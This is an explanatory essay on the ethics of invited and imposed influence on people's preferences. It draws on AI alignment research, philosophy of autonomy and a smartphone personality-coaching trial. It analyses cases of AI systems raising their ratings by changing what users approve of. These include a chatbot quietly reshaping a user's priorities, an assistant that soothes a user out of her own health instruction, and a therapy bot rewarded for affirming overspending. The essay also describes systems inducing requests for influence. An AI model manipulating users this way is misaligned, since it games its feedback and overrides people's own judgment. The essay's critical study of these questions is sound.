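# Invited and Imposed Influence on a Person's Preferences

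## Asked-for and unasked-for influence, and whose judgment should count

What people want changes over their lives, and other people contribute to much of the change. People seek out some of this influence, such as when they hire coaches or see therapists in the hope of caring about different things. Much of it comes unasked, through advertising, family or the software they use every day. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers argue over when such influence wrongs a person. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given the argument new practical importance, because developers train chatbots and recommender systems on people's reactions, and those systems can change those people in turn.

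Ruth and Joan are hypothetical accountants who have both made promotion their main goal since their twenties. At forty, Ruth decides she no longer wants to live this way and hires a coach to help her care less about rank and more about her evenings. Six months later, she does. Joan seeks no such help, but she uses a chatbot to draft her emails. Its developer trained it to earn high ratings, and relaxed users happen to rate more generously than driven ones, so it learned to praise finishing work early and to pass over talk of advancement. After six months, Joan's priorities have changed in the same way as Ruth's, and both women are glad of the change.

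Someone seems to have overstepped with Joan but not with Ruth, even though the result was the same for both. The most obvious explanation is that Ruth asked to be influenced. Theories of autonomy differ on whether asking matters in itself or only tends to accompany something else that does.

### Asking, consenting, approving

A preference is what a person wants or values, including settled values and tastes. A change in factual belief alone is not a change in preference. If Ruth had dropped her plans only because she learned that partners at her firm earn less than she thought, she would still want what she always wanted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways in which preferences do change: people adapt to what is available to them, their preferences drift, they learn and reflect, and sometimes they change their values on purpose,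 for instance by practicing an art until they can appreciate it. Ruth did something like the last of these, with help.

Attributing a change to influence requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the way the person's wants would have developed if the system had done nothing. If Joan's ambition would have faded at the same pace without the chatbot, the chatbot did not influence it. Nobody can observe that baseline directly, and it is harder to estimate because people's answers vary even without outside influence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get a scarce kidney. When shown the same pair again, participants switched their answer about 6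 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some of that may be honest rethinking and some is probably fatigue, so a changed answer does not by itself show that someone was influenced.

Influence on a person's preferences is invited if the person asked for it before it began. It is imposed if the person did not ask for it, even if they later approve of it. Ruth's coach is an example of invited influence, and Joan's chatbot is an example of imposed influence.

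Consenting to influence is weaker than asking for it. Suppose a doctor proposes a program meant to remove a patient's taste for alcohol, and the patient agrees. Strictly, this is imposed influence, because the doctor proposed it. The term sounds too harsh for what may be good medicine, but "imposed" here describes only who initiated the change, not whether it wronged the patient. Retrospective approval, the later judgment that the change was right, can occur without either asking or consent, as it does in Joan's case. It can also be absent when someone did ask, since Ruth might have requested the change, got exactly what she asked for, and hated it.

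Whether a person asked for influence also doesn't determine whether it is open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), people commonly think that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. One influential account defines it as hidden influence. That definition fits Joan's chatbot well, but it fits badly with nagging and guilt trips, which most people call manipulative even though they are easy to notice. Imposed influence can therefore be open, and a person can invite influence whose workings she won't notice at the time, as when she pays for hypnosis.

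### Earning approval by changing what people approve of

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a numerical score and stands in for what a person wants. In practice, much of the score comes from signs of approval, such as clicks or ratings. Training can raise the score by leading the system either to do better by the person's standard or to change that standard.

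Carroll and Foote's group illustrate the second with a user called Alice, who is worried about her health. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises that more than endlessly encouraging her to eat better, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might well have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

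A person has one standard for judging such a change before it happens and another afterwards. If the change came from learning, there is a fair case for letting her later self decide, since she knows more. Zhi-Xuan's group point out that this case fails when the values themselves have shifted, because the new preferences are then in no sense better informed than the old ones. Neither self's judgment should count for more just because it came earlier or later.

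Current practice nonetheless favors the later self. Chatbot developers commonly have people compare answers after reading them, then train the system toward the answers people preferred. Carroll and colleagues consider this close to letting the final self judge everything, a standard they call a carte blanche for influence. Under that standard, anything that persuades the judge, including flattery, scores well. A person's judgment may be unreliable even before their preferences have changed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a therapy chatbot that learns from simulated users' ratings from one to ten. Some of these users want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while others want it to tell them not to. The first group's ratings reward bad therapy from the opening message.

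Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would still count the later self's judgment. One of the limits they propose on how an AI system may change a person over time is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person at the end not be too dissatisfied with the process that changed them. Joan and Alice both pass this test, so it badly needs the further limits Kanwal and Tran also want, among them a guard against manipulation. They also hold that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, which is true of influence in general but does not justify any particular instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to rebut a parallel argument about nudges. Some bumping is inevitable on a packed subway car, but this does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

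### A judge the system cannot reach

If an AI system can tamper with its judge, the natural remedy is an uninfluenced evaluator, which is a person, or a model of a person, who judges the system's results without having been influenced by it. The simplest version is a model of the user as she was before the system could influence her. If we record what Joan wants on the first day and score everything by that, the chatbot gains nothing by turning her into a more generous rater.

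*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) illustrates the reasoning with an agent that learns what to value by asking a parent. The mother's answer is the correct one, but the father is closer, so the standard agent asks him and does well by its own measure. An agent with a corrected learning process asks the mother. The correction requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent."

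In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues judge preference shifts against two baselines. The first, which they describe as very crude, is the user's initial preferences. The second is how those preferences would have shifted without the recommender, which they approximate by imagining that the user sees random recommendations. In a simulation, a recommender that optimized for long-run engagement scored 35 percent lower on their measure than a short-sighted one, which scored 40 percent lower than one penalized for shifting users' preferences. They concede that the measure will also penalize some harmless recommenders.

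Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove a system's incentive to steer its user's preferences. They score the system as though those preferences had developed under some default action, so steering them doesn't improve the score. The preferences may still change as a side effect. They hope that even if targeted pressure can change people's preferences, those preferences will withstand untargeted influence. This is an assumption, and they call proving such stability an open challenge.

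### The therapy objection

All of this seems about right for Joan's chatbot, but it gives the wrong result for Ruth's coach. If we judge the coaching by what Ruth wanted on the day she booked it, she has stopped pursuing a promotion she valued and has only free evenings to show for it. This standard therefore gives the coaching a lower score the better it works.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot whose developers first learn a model of his preferences and then train the chatbot to satisfy it. Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and we should expect the chatbot to encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later. Switching to the no-influence baseline would help Charlie, because it lets him grow out of his habits at his own pace. It would not help a client who goes to therapy because she doesn't change on her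 own. Removing the system's incentive to steer would not help her either, because a therapist's job is to try to change something in the client.

The same paper tries a compromise that permits influence only if every self the person might become would rate the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. Ruth's old self counts a lost promotion as a loss, so the coach would not be allowed to influence her. In many of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, identifies two opposite errors that all these schemes have to avoid: AI systems may cause illegitimate changes of value, and they may prevent legitimate ones.

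A defender of the uninfluenced evaluator can reply that the earlier Ruth wanted promotion but also wanted to stop wanting it, and that an evaluator based only on her ranking of outcomes leaves out the second wish. Carroll and Foote's group admit that their models can express a wish about influence only indirectly, and suggest letting a person's standard judge the move from one standard to another. This answers part of the objection, because under a model of the earlier Ruth that included her request, the coaching would no longer count as a plain failure.

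It would still lack a way to grade the result. Ruth went to a coach because she distrusted her old way of weighing a free evening against a title, but neither she nor anyone else could have said in advance exactly how the new weighing ought to come out. Someone grading it has to use the new standard, and the person who has that standard is Ruth, whom the coach changed.

A proposed repair is therefore to treat invited change differently. The uninfluenced evaluator keeps its authority over everything the person did not ask for, but the later self's approval can count for changes the person invited. People already treat coaches and teachers roughly this way. The proposal also relies heavily on the invitation.

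### What an invitation covers

An invitation to influence someone has limits on who may do it, what they may change, by what means, and for how long. Ruth invited one coach, so if the coach hands half the sessions over to an app, her invitation may not cover the app. She asked to care less about rank, so a coach who also talked her out of her religion would be doing so uninvited, even if she were pleased afterward. She expected conversation and exercises, and would have had grounds to complain if the coach had used drugs. Most real requests leave at least one of these limits unspecified, and the influencer then decides it.

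The hardest part of a request for influence to settle is when it should end. Alice set no end date when she told the assistant to refuse her unhealthy food. When she later asks it to disregard that instruction, it must overrule either the earlier Alice or the later one. Carroll and colleagues adapt a related case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he finds that he dislikes it. If the assistant keeps serving his earlier wish, it keeps him doing work he no longer wants to do. This is a reason to let the later self stop the influence at any time. But successful influence may also remove the desire to stop it, so the fact that Ruth never stopped her sessions is weaker evidence than it looks.

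A request can be complete in all four respects and still have a bad origin. Suppose Joan's chatbot spent the spring remarking on how tired she sounded, until one evening she pleaded with it to help her care less about her job. If the chatbot brought about that plea in order to be allowed to influence her, it is an induced request, though its wording could be identical to Ruth's. The proposed repair makes this danger worse, because if influence is judged less strictly once a person requests it, a system that depends on approval also benefits from inducing requests.

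Every request has some outside influence behind it. Ruth may have got the idea from a friend or from the coach's own leaflet. The definition of an induced request therefore depends on purpose, which is hard to establish in software. Farquhar and colleagues use a workable substitute. They treat a system as intentionally influencing something if it has an incentive to influence it and does so. By that test, any system that benefits from invitations and has helped bring one about is suspect from the start.

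It is unclear whether an invitation can be modelled at all. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that turns a man into a contented conspiracy theorist can have exactly the same mathematical form as one that nudges a tired woman into exercise she is later glad of, so whatever separates the two has to come from outside that form. The problem is harder for people who never asked, because the only consent available is predicted consent, meaning consent that a model or another person expects they would have given. It is also unclear whether an invitation can be faked, or induced so gently that neither the person nor an auditor would notice. Even if the invitation is genuine and the influencer stays within its scope, it may not settle whose later judgment counts. Ruth's gladness may be evidence that the change was good for her, but Joan is glad too, and gladness may be no more than what successful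 influence feels like from the inside.

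## The researcher who made herself an addict: why arranging a change matters

Doubts about an invitation usually concern the other party, such as whether the coach kept to what Ruth asked for or whether the chatbot put the idea into Joan's head. The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case with no other party. An addiction specialist decides, after careful reflection, to make herself a heroin addict to experience certain phenomena directly. She works at acquiring desires for heroin that she cannot resist, and she succeeds. Later she becomes convinced that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. She rationally judges that she ought to get rid of the desire at once, but she can't.

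The addiction researcher chose the change, the means, and even that the desire would be irresistible. Mele thinks the change is plainly not hers throughout, which would mean that arranging a change is not enough to make it one's own. Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History* that Mele separates autonomy, or self-government, over how a desire develops from autonomy over whether one goes on having it. The researcher had the first kind but has lost the second. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first kind, which is where arranging a change makes the most difference.

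### When a value counts as compelled

In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Mele says that one way a person can fail to hold a value autonomously is by being compelled to hold it. His technical sense of "compelled", which Weimer quotes, has two conditions. First, the person must have acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles or to adopt a value after informed, critical reflection. Second, because of that bypassing, she must be practically unable to shed the value. Mele says that, very roughly, a value is unsheddable if the person can neither eradicate nor significantly weaken it over the period in question. She might be able to drop it in some circumstances, but her psychology prevents her from bringing them about and they won't arise by themselves.

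A value is compelled only if a person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities and she cannot give it up. A value implanted in her last night that she could drop this morning is not compelled, and neither is one she reasoned her way into and now cannot give up. The bypassing also need not be deliberate. Mele imagines stray electromagnetic fields in the Bermuda Triangle replacing a woman's values, and he counts her capacities as bypassed just as if a team of brainwashers had done it.

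Two qualifications in Mele's account make it matter whether the person asked for the change. The first is that bypassing does not count if the person arranged it or did it herself. Suppose a smoker books a hypnotist to give her a disgust for tobacco. He does it during a trance in which she can't evaluate anything, and she can't get rid of the disgust afterwards. Mele's account does not treat the disgust as compelled, because she arranged it. If the hypnotist had crept into her bedroom and done the same thing uninvited, the disgust could well be compelled, even though it would feel the same to her.

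The reason for the exemption is easiest to see in the researcher's case. Weimer holds that the researcher's craving did not bypass her capacities for self-control, because those capacities produced it. Even if heroin does bypass them, by acting on the brain without engaging anyone's powers of reflection, the exemption applies because she arranged for it to do so. Either way, her judgment controlled the start of the process.

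Under the second qualification, a person is not compelled to hold a value if something else she cares about, or used to care about, would support her identifying with it. If the smoker had always prized her health, her disgust might not count as compelled, even after the uninvited bedroom visit. Someone could try to exploit this by implanting a love of clean living first and the disgust second, then citing the first in support of the second. Mele rules this out by refusing to count any supporting attitude that is itself an unsheddable product of "unsolicited" bypassing.

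That one word prevents a manipulator from creating his own authorization. It also allows an attitude the person did solicit to support later changes she never asked for. A single request could then authorize much more than she intended, which fits poorly with the idea that invitations have a limited scope. And the word gives little protection against an induced request. When Joan pleads with her chatbot after a spring of remarks about how tired she sounds, the remarks have probably influenced her through ordinary reflection, and she could still drop the wish. Mele's exclusion doesn't apply because no unsheddable attitude has been implanted in her.

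### From arranging to consenting

In later work on when people are morally responsible for what they do, Mele uses consent in place of solicitation. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he restates a condition from his 2019 book *Manipulated Agents*. His preferred kind of example is an exceptionally kind person who worked hard to become kind. She goes to sleep one night, and the next morning she wakes with the values of a ruthless killer and acts on them.

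The condition clears her of responsibility if four things are true. First, for years, until the manipulators reached her, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. Second, she was morally responsible for having those values. Third, very recent manipulation suddenly and radically changed them, and she neither consented to the manipulation nor is morally responsible for it. Fourth, the change left her either unable to act otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other, or able to do so only by drawing on values that were also implanted and radically unlike her old ones.

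She would lose this excuse if she had hired the manipulators, or if they had proposed the change and she had simply agreed. The two versions of Mele's view therefore differ over people like the patient whose doctor suggests a program to remove his taste for alcohol. He certainly consented to the change, but it is doubtful that he arranged it. The 2019 wording is easier to satisfy, perhaps because it serves a different purpose. We may reasonably hold someone to the consequences of what he agreed to without thinking that he arranged it.

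A person can also lose an excuse without being responsible. Mele deliberately stops at what he calls a negative requirement, which specifies what sort of history a responsible person must lack and leaves open what sort, if any, she must have. He also doesn't think that every uninvited change excuses a person. One of his characters, Phil, believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning, Phil spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to deny him that credit.

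These conditions describe brainwashing well, but they fit Joan's case poorly. Her priorities drifted over six months, she can probably still revise them, and she does nothing now that was unthinkable to her before. She is therefore not compelled in the 1995 sense, and the 2019 condition does not excuse her. If the chatbot still overstepped, the reason must be something short of compulsion.

### Whether the past matters at all

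Harry Frankfurt would have denied that Joan's past makes any difference to whether her new priorities are hers. On his view, people are responsible for what they do if they want to do it, stand wholeheartedly behind that desire, and have the desire reasonably well integrated with the rest of their psychology. If those conditions are met, he writes in a sentence Mele quotes, "it really does not matter how he got that way." McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, cites a passage in which Frankfurt allows that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and holds that even then the person would be responsible for the conduct it led to. Frankfurt reasoned that circumstances we don't control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether those circumstances include a manipulator.

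This position accounts surprisingly well for the addiction researcher. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) discusses Frankfurt's own pair of addicts. Neither can resist the drug, but one endorses his craving and the other is alienated from hers. The researcher starts out like the first and ends up like the second. Frankfurt can therefore say, without knowing how the craving originated, that it was hers while she endorsed it and became an alien force when she turned against it. To find out whether origins matter, we need to compare two people who are psychologically alike and differ only in how they became that way.

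Mele describes a philosopher, Ann, who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her equally talented colleague has decided, after years of reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants the colleague to work like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to work out Ann's hierarchy of values and brainwashers to install it in the colleague, erasing whatever competes with it. The colleague wakes up with a great enthusiasm for work. This surprises her, and she supposes that she must have grown tired of her old life without noticing. When she examines her new values carefully, she finds that she fully supports them.

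Ann's colleague has everything Frankfurt requires. Mele nevertheless calls her condition "ersatz self-government", because the dean and his helpers chose the direction of her life. If the two women really are alike inside, then only their pasts can explain why Ann is autonomous and her colleague is not.

Talbert takes Frankfurt's side, at least about blame. He argues that blame responds to the attitudes that people's actions express, and the colleague's actions express her own attitudes. If her new zeal led her to injure Ann deliberately to hold back Ann's research, it would be odd to tell Ann to regard this like an accident or a mauling by a wild animal. Talbert also asks how long the brainwashing could excuse the colleague. It is hard to believe that she could go ten years without doing anything that deserved praise or blame. Yet if she isn't responsible on the first morning, it is unclear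 what could make her responsible later, since the brainwashing will also distort any later review of her values.

McKenna also imagines a god who instantly creates a thirty-year-old woman with false memories. Another woman reaches thirty in the usual way and happens to be exactly the same inside. Both then face the same choice and decide the same way. If the second acts freely, it seems arbitrary to deny this of the first merely because her history took a moment instead of thirty years. But the first woman didn't choose her values any more than Ann's colleague did. McKenna does not think this settles the matter, and concedes that the brainwashing case strongly supports treating only Ann as free. Mele can also reply that the instantly created woman had no earlier values for anyone to erase. His 2019 condition therefore does not apply to her, and he can remain undecided about her while keeping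 his view of people whose values were overridden.

Talbert's most damaging argument challenges the importance of arranging the change oneself. Another of Mele's characters, Chuck, enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but sometimes felt guilty about it. He set out to get rid of his misgivings and succeeded, so he arranged his own wholeheartedness. Talbert argues that only someone who already had an early form of a killer's values would choose to do that, and Chuck did not choose those values. If we require him to be responsible for them too, we have no principled place to stop, because we could require the same for whatever produced them.

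This does show that arranging a change cannot make anyone the ultimate author of herself. But the case for taking Ruth's request seriously requires only that we distinguish a change her existing judgment set in motion from one that bypassed it, and we can often do that without tracing her life back to infancy.

Talbert is persuasive about blame, but whether Ann may resent her colleague is a separate question from whether the colleague's contentment counts at all in the dean's favor. Talbert grants that the dean flagrantly disregarded the colleague's rights. He also suggests that the lost chance to become someone else may not seem a great loss to her now, since she is pleased with who she is. But she is pleased because the dean paid to make her so. We can learn from her approval whose values she now acts on, but not whether giving them to her was an improvement.

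### Whether she would have resisted

John Christman's early account examines the process that formed a desire and the person's attitude to it. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) observes that inner harmony does not protect against manipulation, because conditioning can leave someone with a perfectly coherent set of desires that is entirely the work of other people, and can do this to a whole life as easily as to a single desire.

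Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's test for whether a desire is autonomous, which has three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not caused by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

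Ruth passes easily, since she watched herself change and paid for the change. Ann's colleague fails, because normal persuasion had already not worked on her. Joan never attended to what the chatbot was doing, so her result depends on whether she would have resisted if she had seen it passing over talk of advancement to earn a better rating. Many people would have, so the test can explain what was wrong in her case without claiming that anyone compelled her. But this explanation relies on a hypothetical condition, and Christman (1993) admits in *Defending Historical Autonomy* that such conditions are notoriously problematic, because irrelevant accidents could alter the imagined response. If Joan had noticed what the chatbot was doing just after her boss insulted her, for example, she might have welcomed its help.

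In his reply to Mele, Christman also recognizes that a person's view of a trait can differ from her view of how she got it. He writes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used. Joan could likewise be glad of her free evenings but furious about the method. Christman's test concerns the process, whereas people who approve of a change in retrospect are usually approving of its result.

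The test requires less than an invitation, since a person can fail to resist something she would never have requested. But Christman gives great weight to an actual request. He argues in a footnote that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For her, the process is an expression of self-government, however unconventional. His conclusion matches Mele's exemption for arranged bypassing, but he states it more boldly.

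He has since replaced the test. According to Weimer, the new one asks whether the person would feel alienated from a value after sustained critical reflection on it in light of how it arose. Weimer doubts that this can distinguish psychological twins such as Ann and her colleague, because the answer depends on the mind the person has now, which in the colleague's case is the product of brainwashing.

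### Keeping a change one began

Under Christman's early test, a desire that once counts as autonomous always will. Mele used the addiction researcher to attack this implication. She worked to develop her craving rather than resisting it, and she was thinking clearly when she did. The test therefore counts the craving as autonomous for as long as it lasts, even when she is desperate to be rid of it.

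In 1993 Mele added a requirement: a person has a desire autonomously during some period only if she can shed it then or does not rationally judge it best to. The researcher doesn't meet this requirement, because she can't shed her craving and rationally judges it best to. Mele left the requirement out of his 1995 theory, and Weimer points out that the theory therefore can't explain what is wrong in her case. Under that theory, a person fails to have a desire autonomously only if she is compelled to have it, and the researcher isn't compelled, because her own judgment brought the craving about. Yet Mele uses her case in the same book to show that developing a desire autonomously isn't enough for having it autonomously.

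Weimer thinks it would be much too strong to fix the problem by treating every unsheddable value as a failure of autonomy, wherever it came from. Luther's convictions would then count as failures, and so would the love of a father so devoted to his children that he could not uproot it if he tried. Ruth's case might count too, if in a year she can no longer make herself care about titles. Mele's 1993 requirement avoids all three results, since none of these people judges that the value should go.

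Weimer thinks Mele's requirement is too weak, and invents a second experimental addict, Beth, to show it. Beth has exceptional willpower and access to rehabilitation programs, so she could give up heroin if she decided to. But the addiction has taken away her ability to consider whether to quit. When she isn't absorbed in a high, she is entirely focused on the next fix. If she did try to think about stopping, she would lose her train of thought, or would conclude against the evidence that she had everything under control. Beth satisfies the requirement because she could carry out a decision to quit, but Weimer holds that she is just as stuck as the first researcher.

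Weimer's own condition therefore has two parts. The person must be disposed and able to review a value rationally when disturbing or unexpected evidence shows that it needs review. She must also be able to shed the value if she rationally concludes that she should. Beth fails the first part, and the addiction researcher fails the second. Luther normally passes both, but Weimer imagines someone showing him, the night before his famous stand, reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the crucial Bible passages a generation earlier. If Luther could not take in this evidence, or took it in but could not act on it, we would begin to doubt that he governed his convictions.

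The condition does not require anyone to keep re-examining her values. Weimer is content for people to run on "auto pilot" until something calls for attention. Whether something does depends partly on what they have already considered. Luther need not reopen his views because of an argument for indulgences that he has already studied and rejected, but a less learned reformer might have to. Similarly, the more Ruth considered before hiring her coach, the fewer later discoveries should give her reason to reconsider.

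Weimer adapted the first part from Richard Arneson, who would let each person decide how much contrary evidence should trigger a review. Weimer imagines that the addiction researcher, distrusting her judgment under heroin, resolves to reconsider only if her husband asks her to. On Arneson's version, she would have to revisit that arrangement if she learned that her husband had become an addict or was planning to use her addiction against her in a custody battle. But evidence that the experiment is unexpectedly dangerous isn't directly about her husband, so it wouldn't oblige her to reconsider anything until he asked her to. Weimer finds this absurd and drops the self-chosen trigger, requiring a review whenever the evidence in fact calls for one.

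He is surely right about the husband, but he declines to say what the objective standard of evidence is, and in practice someone has to apply one. If the influencer applies it, much of the protection disappears. A person can specify in her request who may change her, by what means and until when, and still have no way of noticing that it is time to stop.

The origin of a value still matters. Weimer notes that a brainwashed person who played no part in acquiring a value might satisfy his condition, and he offers it only as an addition to some historical test. Joan probably meets his condition too, since she could presumably rethink her priorities if she learned how the chatbot came to encourage them. By contrast, the addiction researcher arranged her addiction, which made it her own at first, but it stopped being hers when she could no longer act on her judgment that it should end.

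She may still be responsible for it. McKenna distinguishes direct responsibility from derivative responsibility, which comes from something a person freely did earlier, as a drunk driver's comes from the decision to drink. Ulysses freely had himself tied to the mast, and McKenna describes him as coerced "by his former self" while the sirens sang. People who ask in advance for psychiatric treatment they expect to refuse bind themselves in a similar way. McKenna thinks someone whose reckless drug use leads to an unwanted addiction can be derivatively responsible without being even derivatively free. He would probably reserve derivative freedom for people who welcome the state they are in.

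Beth, however, welcomes her addiction. That is a bad reason to call her free, and it also exposes a weakness in the proposal to count the later self's approval whenever the person invited the change. Beth set up her own addiction, so under that rule her contentment would be evidence that the experiment went well, even though she would be content however badly it had gone. The first researcher's regret is better evidence because she reached it by weighing new information that could have supported the opposite conclusion. We should therefore rely on a changed person's approval only if she asked for the change and can still conclude that it was a mistake.

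## A phone coach for people who wanted to change their personality

Beth and the addiction researcher are invented, so nobody can check how their experiments would have turned out. But a milder experiment has been done with real people. In a Swiss trial published in 2021, before chatbots based on language models were common, more than 1,500 people asked a smartphone app to change their personality, and researchers followed them for about six months.

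In *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested an app called PEACH, short for "personality coach". It may be the clearest case of invited influence by software, because users chose what to change about their personality, knew most of the app's methods beforehand and could stop by ignoring their phones.

Personality traits are ways of feeling and behaving as well as wanting, so they aren't quite preferences, but a change in a trait can easily alter what a person cares about. Psychologists commonly work with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, and negative emotionality (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood). *Intervention-related correlated change between personality traits and self-esteem* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of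 someone who makes herself clean her workspace until it becomes a habit. The habit may change how she thinks and feels about clean surroundings, and she may then start tidying the rest of her home.

### What the users asked for

Stieger, Nißen and colleagues (2018) published their study plan in advance in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*. They wanted German-speaking adults who were motivated to change, and excluded anyone who was in therapy or scored high on a screening for psychological problems. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire, saw their results and then picked one of nine goals. Each goal was to increase or decrease one of five traits, but for ethical reasons the researchers did not offer to increase negative emotionality.

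In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024), more than three-quarters of users wanted less negative emotionality, more conscientiousness or more extraversion, in roughly equal numbers. Of the 874 people who completed at least one weekly rating, 57 wanted to become less agreeable.

The coaching lasted ten weeks, with a week of measurement before and after. The chatbot started a conversation every morning with a short film or a piece of research, and every evening with a prompt to reflect. On Sundays users chose one of three suggested tasks, such as tidying part of the flat every day, and made an "if-then" plan for the week. In the first week they told one to three friends or relatives about their goal. In the fourth week they wrote down the pros and cons of changing and of staying the same. A dashboard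 showed their progress.

This request was more complete than Ruth's. Users knew who would coach them, which trait the coaching was meant to change and in which direction, and when it would end. The methods were also fairly clear, because the chatbot followed prewritten paths and the researchers had prepared a fixed set of 108 tasks, twelve for each goal.

The plan gave some users a chatbot that called itself "I" and others one that avoided the word, and the researchers did not tell users about the difference. They expected the first version to build a closer relationship with users and so make the coaching more effective. The difference was small, but users could not take it into account when they agreed. The films also presented the advantages of achieving the chosen goal, which would tend to strengthen the wish that had brought people to the app. Users also earned credits towards a cash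 lottery for taking part.

These people had already installed an app in order to change, so seeing their scores just before they chose a target probably didn't prompt their wish to change. Their choices also made sense to those who knew them. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, found that users who chose to become more conscientious had rated themselves more than a standard deviation below the other participants on that trait, and their friends and families also rated them lower. This seems to be typical, as Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, write that people generally want to change traits that they and others perceive as lacking.

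### What changed, including what nobody chose

The researchers expressed changes in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.5 is usually considered medium. Users who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52, and users who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58. Both changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

To find out what would have happened without the app, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to wait a month before starting. The waiting group's average is close to a no-influence baseline, but it doesn't show how any one person would have changed without the app. People in this group had also asked to change and answered the same weekly questionnaires, but Olaru and colleagues note that the group's traits did not move towards their goals during the wait. Wanting to change and repeatedly rating oneself therefore don't seem to explain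 the first month's result.

After that month the waiting group got the coach too, so there was no longer an untreated group for comparison. The later figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and nobody knows how much they would have changed in six months without help.

Users often got only part of the trait they had chosen. Olaru and colleagues divided each trait into three components. People who wanted more extraversion reported becoming far more sociable (*d* = 0.89), but not significantly more assertive or energetic. Those who wanted more conscientiousness became more productive and organised, but no more responsible. These may have been the changes they wanted. The extraversion group consisted mostly of single men, and Olaru and colleagues suggest that many may have been hoping to find a partner, for which sociability is presumably more useful. If so, users chose a trait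 that was broader than the change they wanted, then narrowed it by choosing where to put their effort.

Some traits that users had not chosen to work on also changed, which Olaru and colleagues attribute to "side-effects" of the coaching. People working on other goals came to feel more comfortable with themselves, just as those trying to reduce negative emotionality did. Users couldn't choose self-esteem as a goal, but Allemand and colleagues found that it rose on average among people who wanted less negative emotionality or more extraversion. In all three of the largest groups, changes in self-esteem were closely associated with changes in personality. Since everyone in these comparisons used the app, some of this might have happened without it. But if one broad process drives both changes, a user can't get the trait she asked for without also changing her opinion of herself.

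Other studies suggest that people can change traits on purpose. Allemand and colleagues describe two earlier studies, with 255 participants in total, of a two-week coaching programme by text message. Participants chose to work on either self-discipline or openness to new activities, and each group gained more than the other in the trait it had chosen. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, trained people in person for eight weeks and found similar effects in older and younger adults.

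### What friends and family saw

PEACH users also asked at least three friends, relatives or partners to rate them. These observers' ratings changed significantly for people who wanted more of a trait (*d* = 0.35), but not for people who wanted less (*d* = −0.22). Most of the second group wanted less negative emotionality, and a drop in worrying may be harder for a friend to see than an increase in going out. The difference could also be partly chance, since −0.22 is in the intended direction and not so far in size from 0.35.

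The observers were the closest thing in this trial to uninfluenced evaluators, because the app did not coach them. But users had told friends and relatives about their goals in the first week, so some observers probably knew what to look for and could have been too ready to see a change. Olaru and colleagues describe an opposite bias, in which people who have known someone for years may mistake new behaviour for a passing fluctuation.

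The more detailed analysis makes the agreement between users and observers look weaker. In the extraversion group, observers reported a significant change only in assertiveness, where users had reported almost none. Users thought their sociability had changed most. The samples were small, so this mismatch may mean little, but it is hard to be confident that users and observers were describing the same change.

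Even perfect agreement would show only that the trait had changed. A mother can confirm that her son has become less agreeable without thinking the change did him any good.

### The users who left

Only 552 of the 1,523 participants, about 36 percent, completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching. They had started out slightly more conscientious than those who left, which is a problem because conscientiousness was one of the trial's main targets. A bigger worry is that people who weren't changing, or disliked how they were changing, had more reason to leave. Allemand and colleagues cite a later follow-up in which the changes lasted a year or even continued, but participants dropped out of that too.

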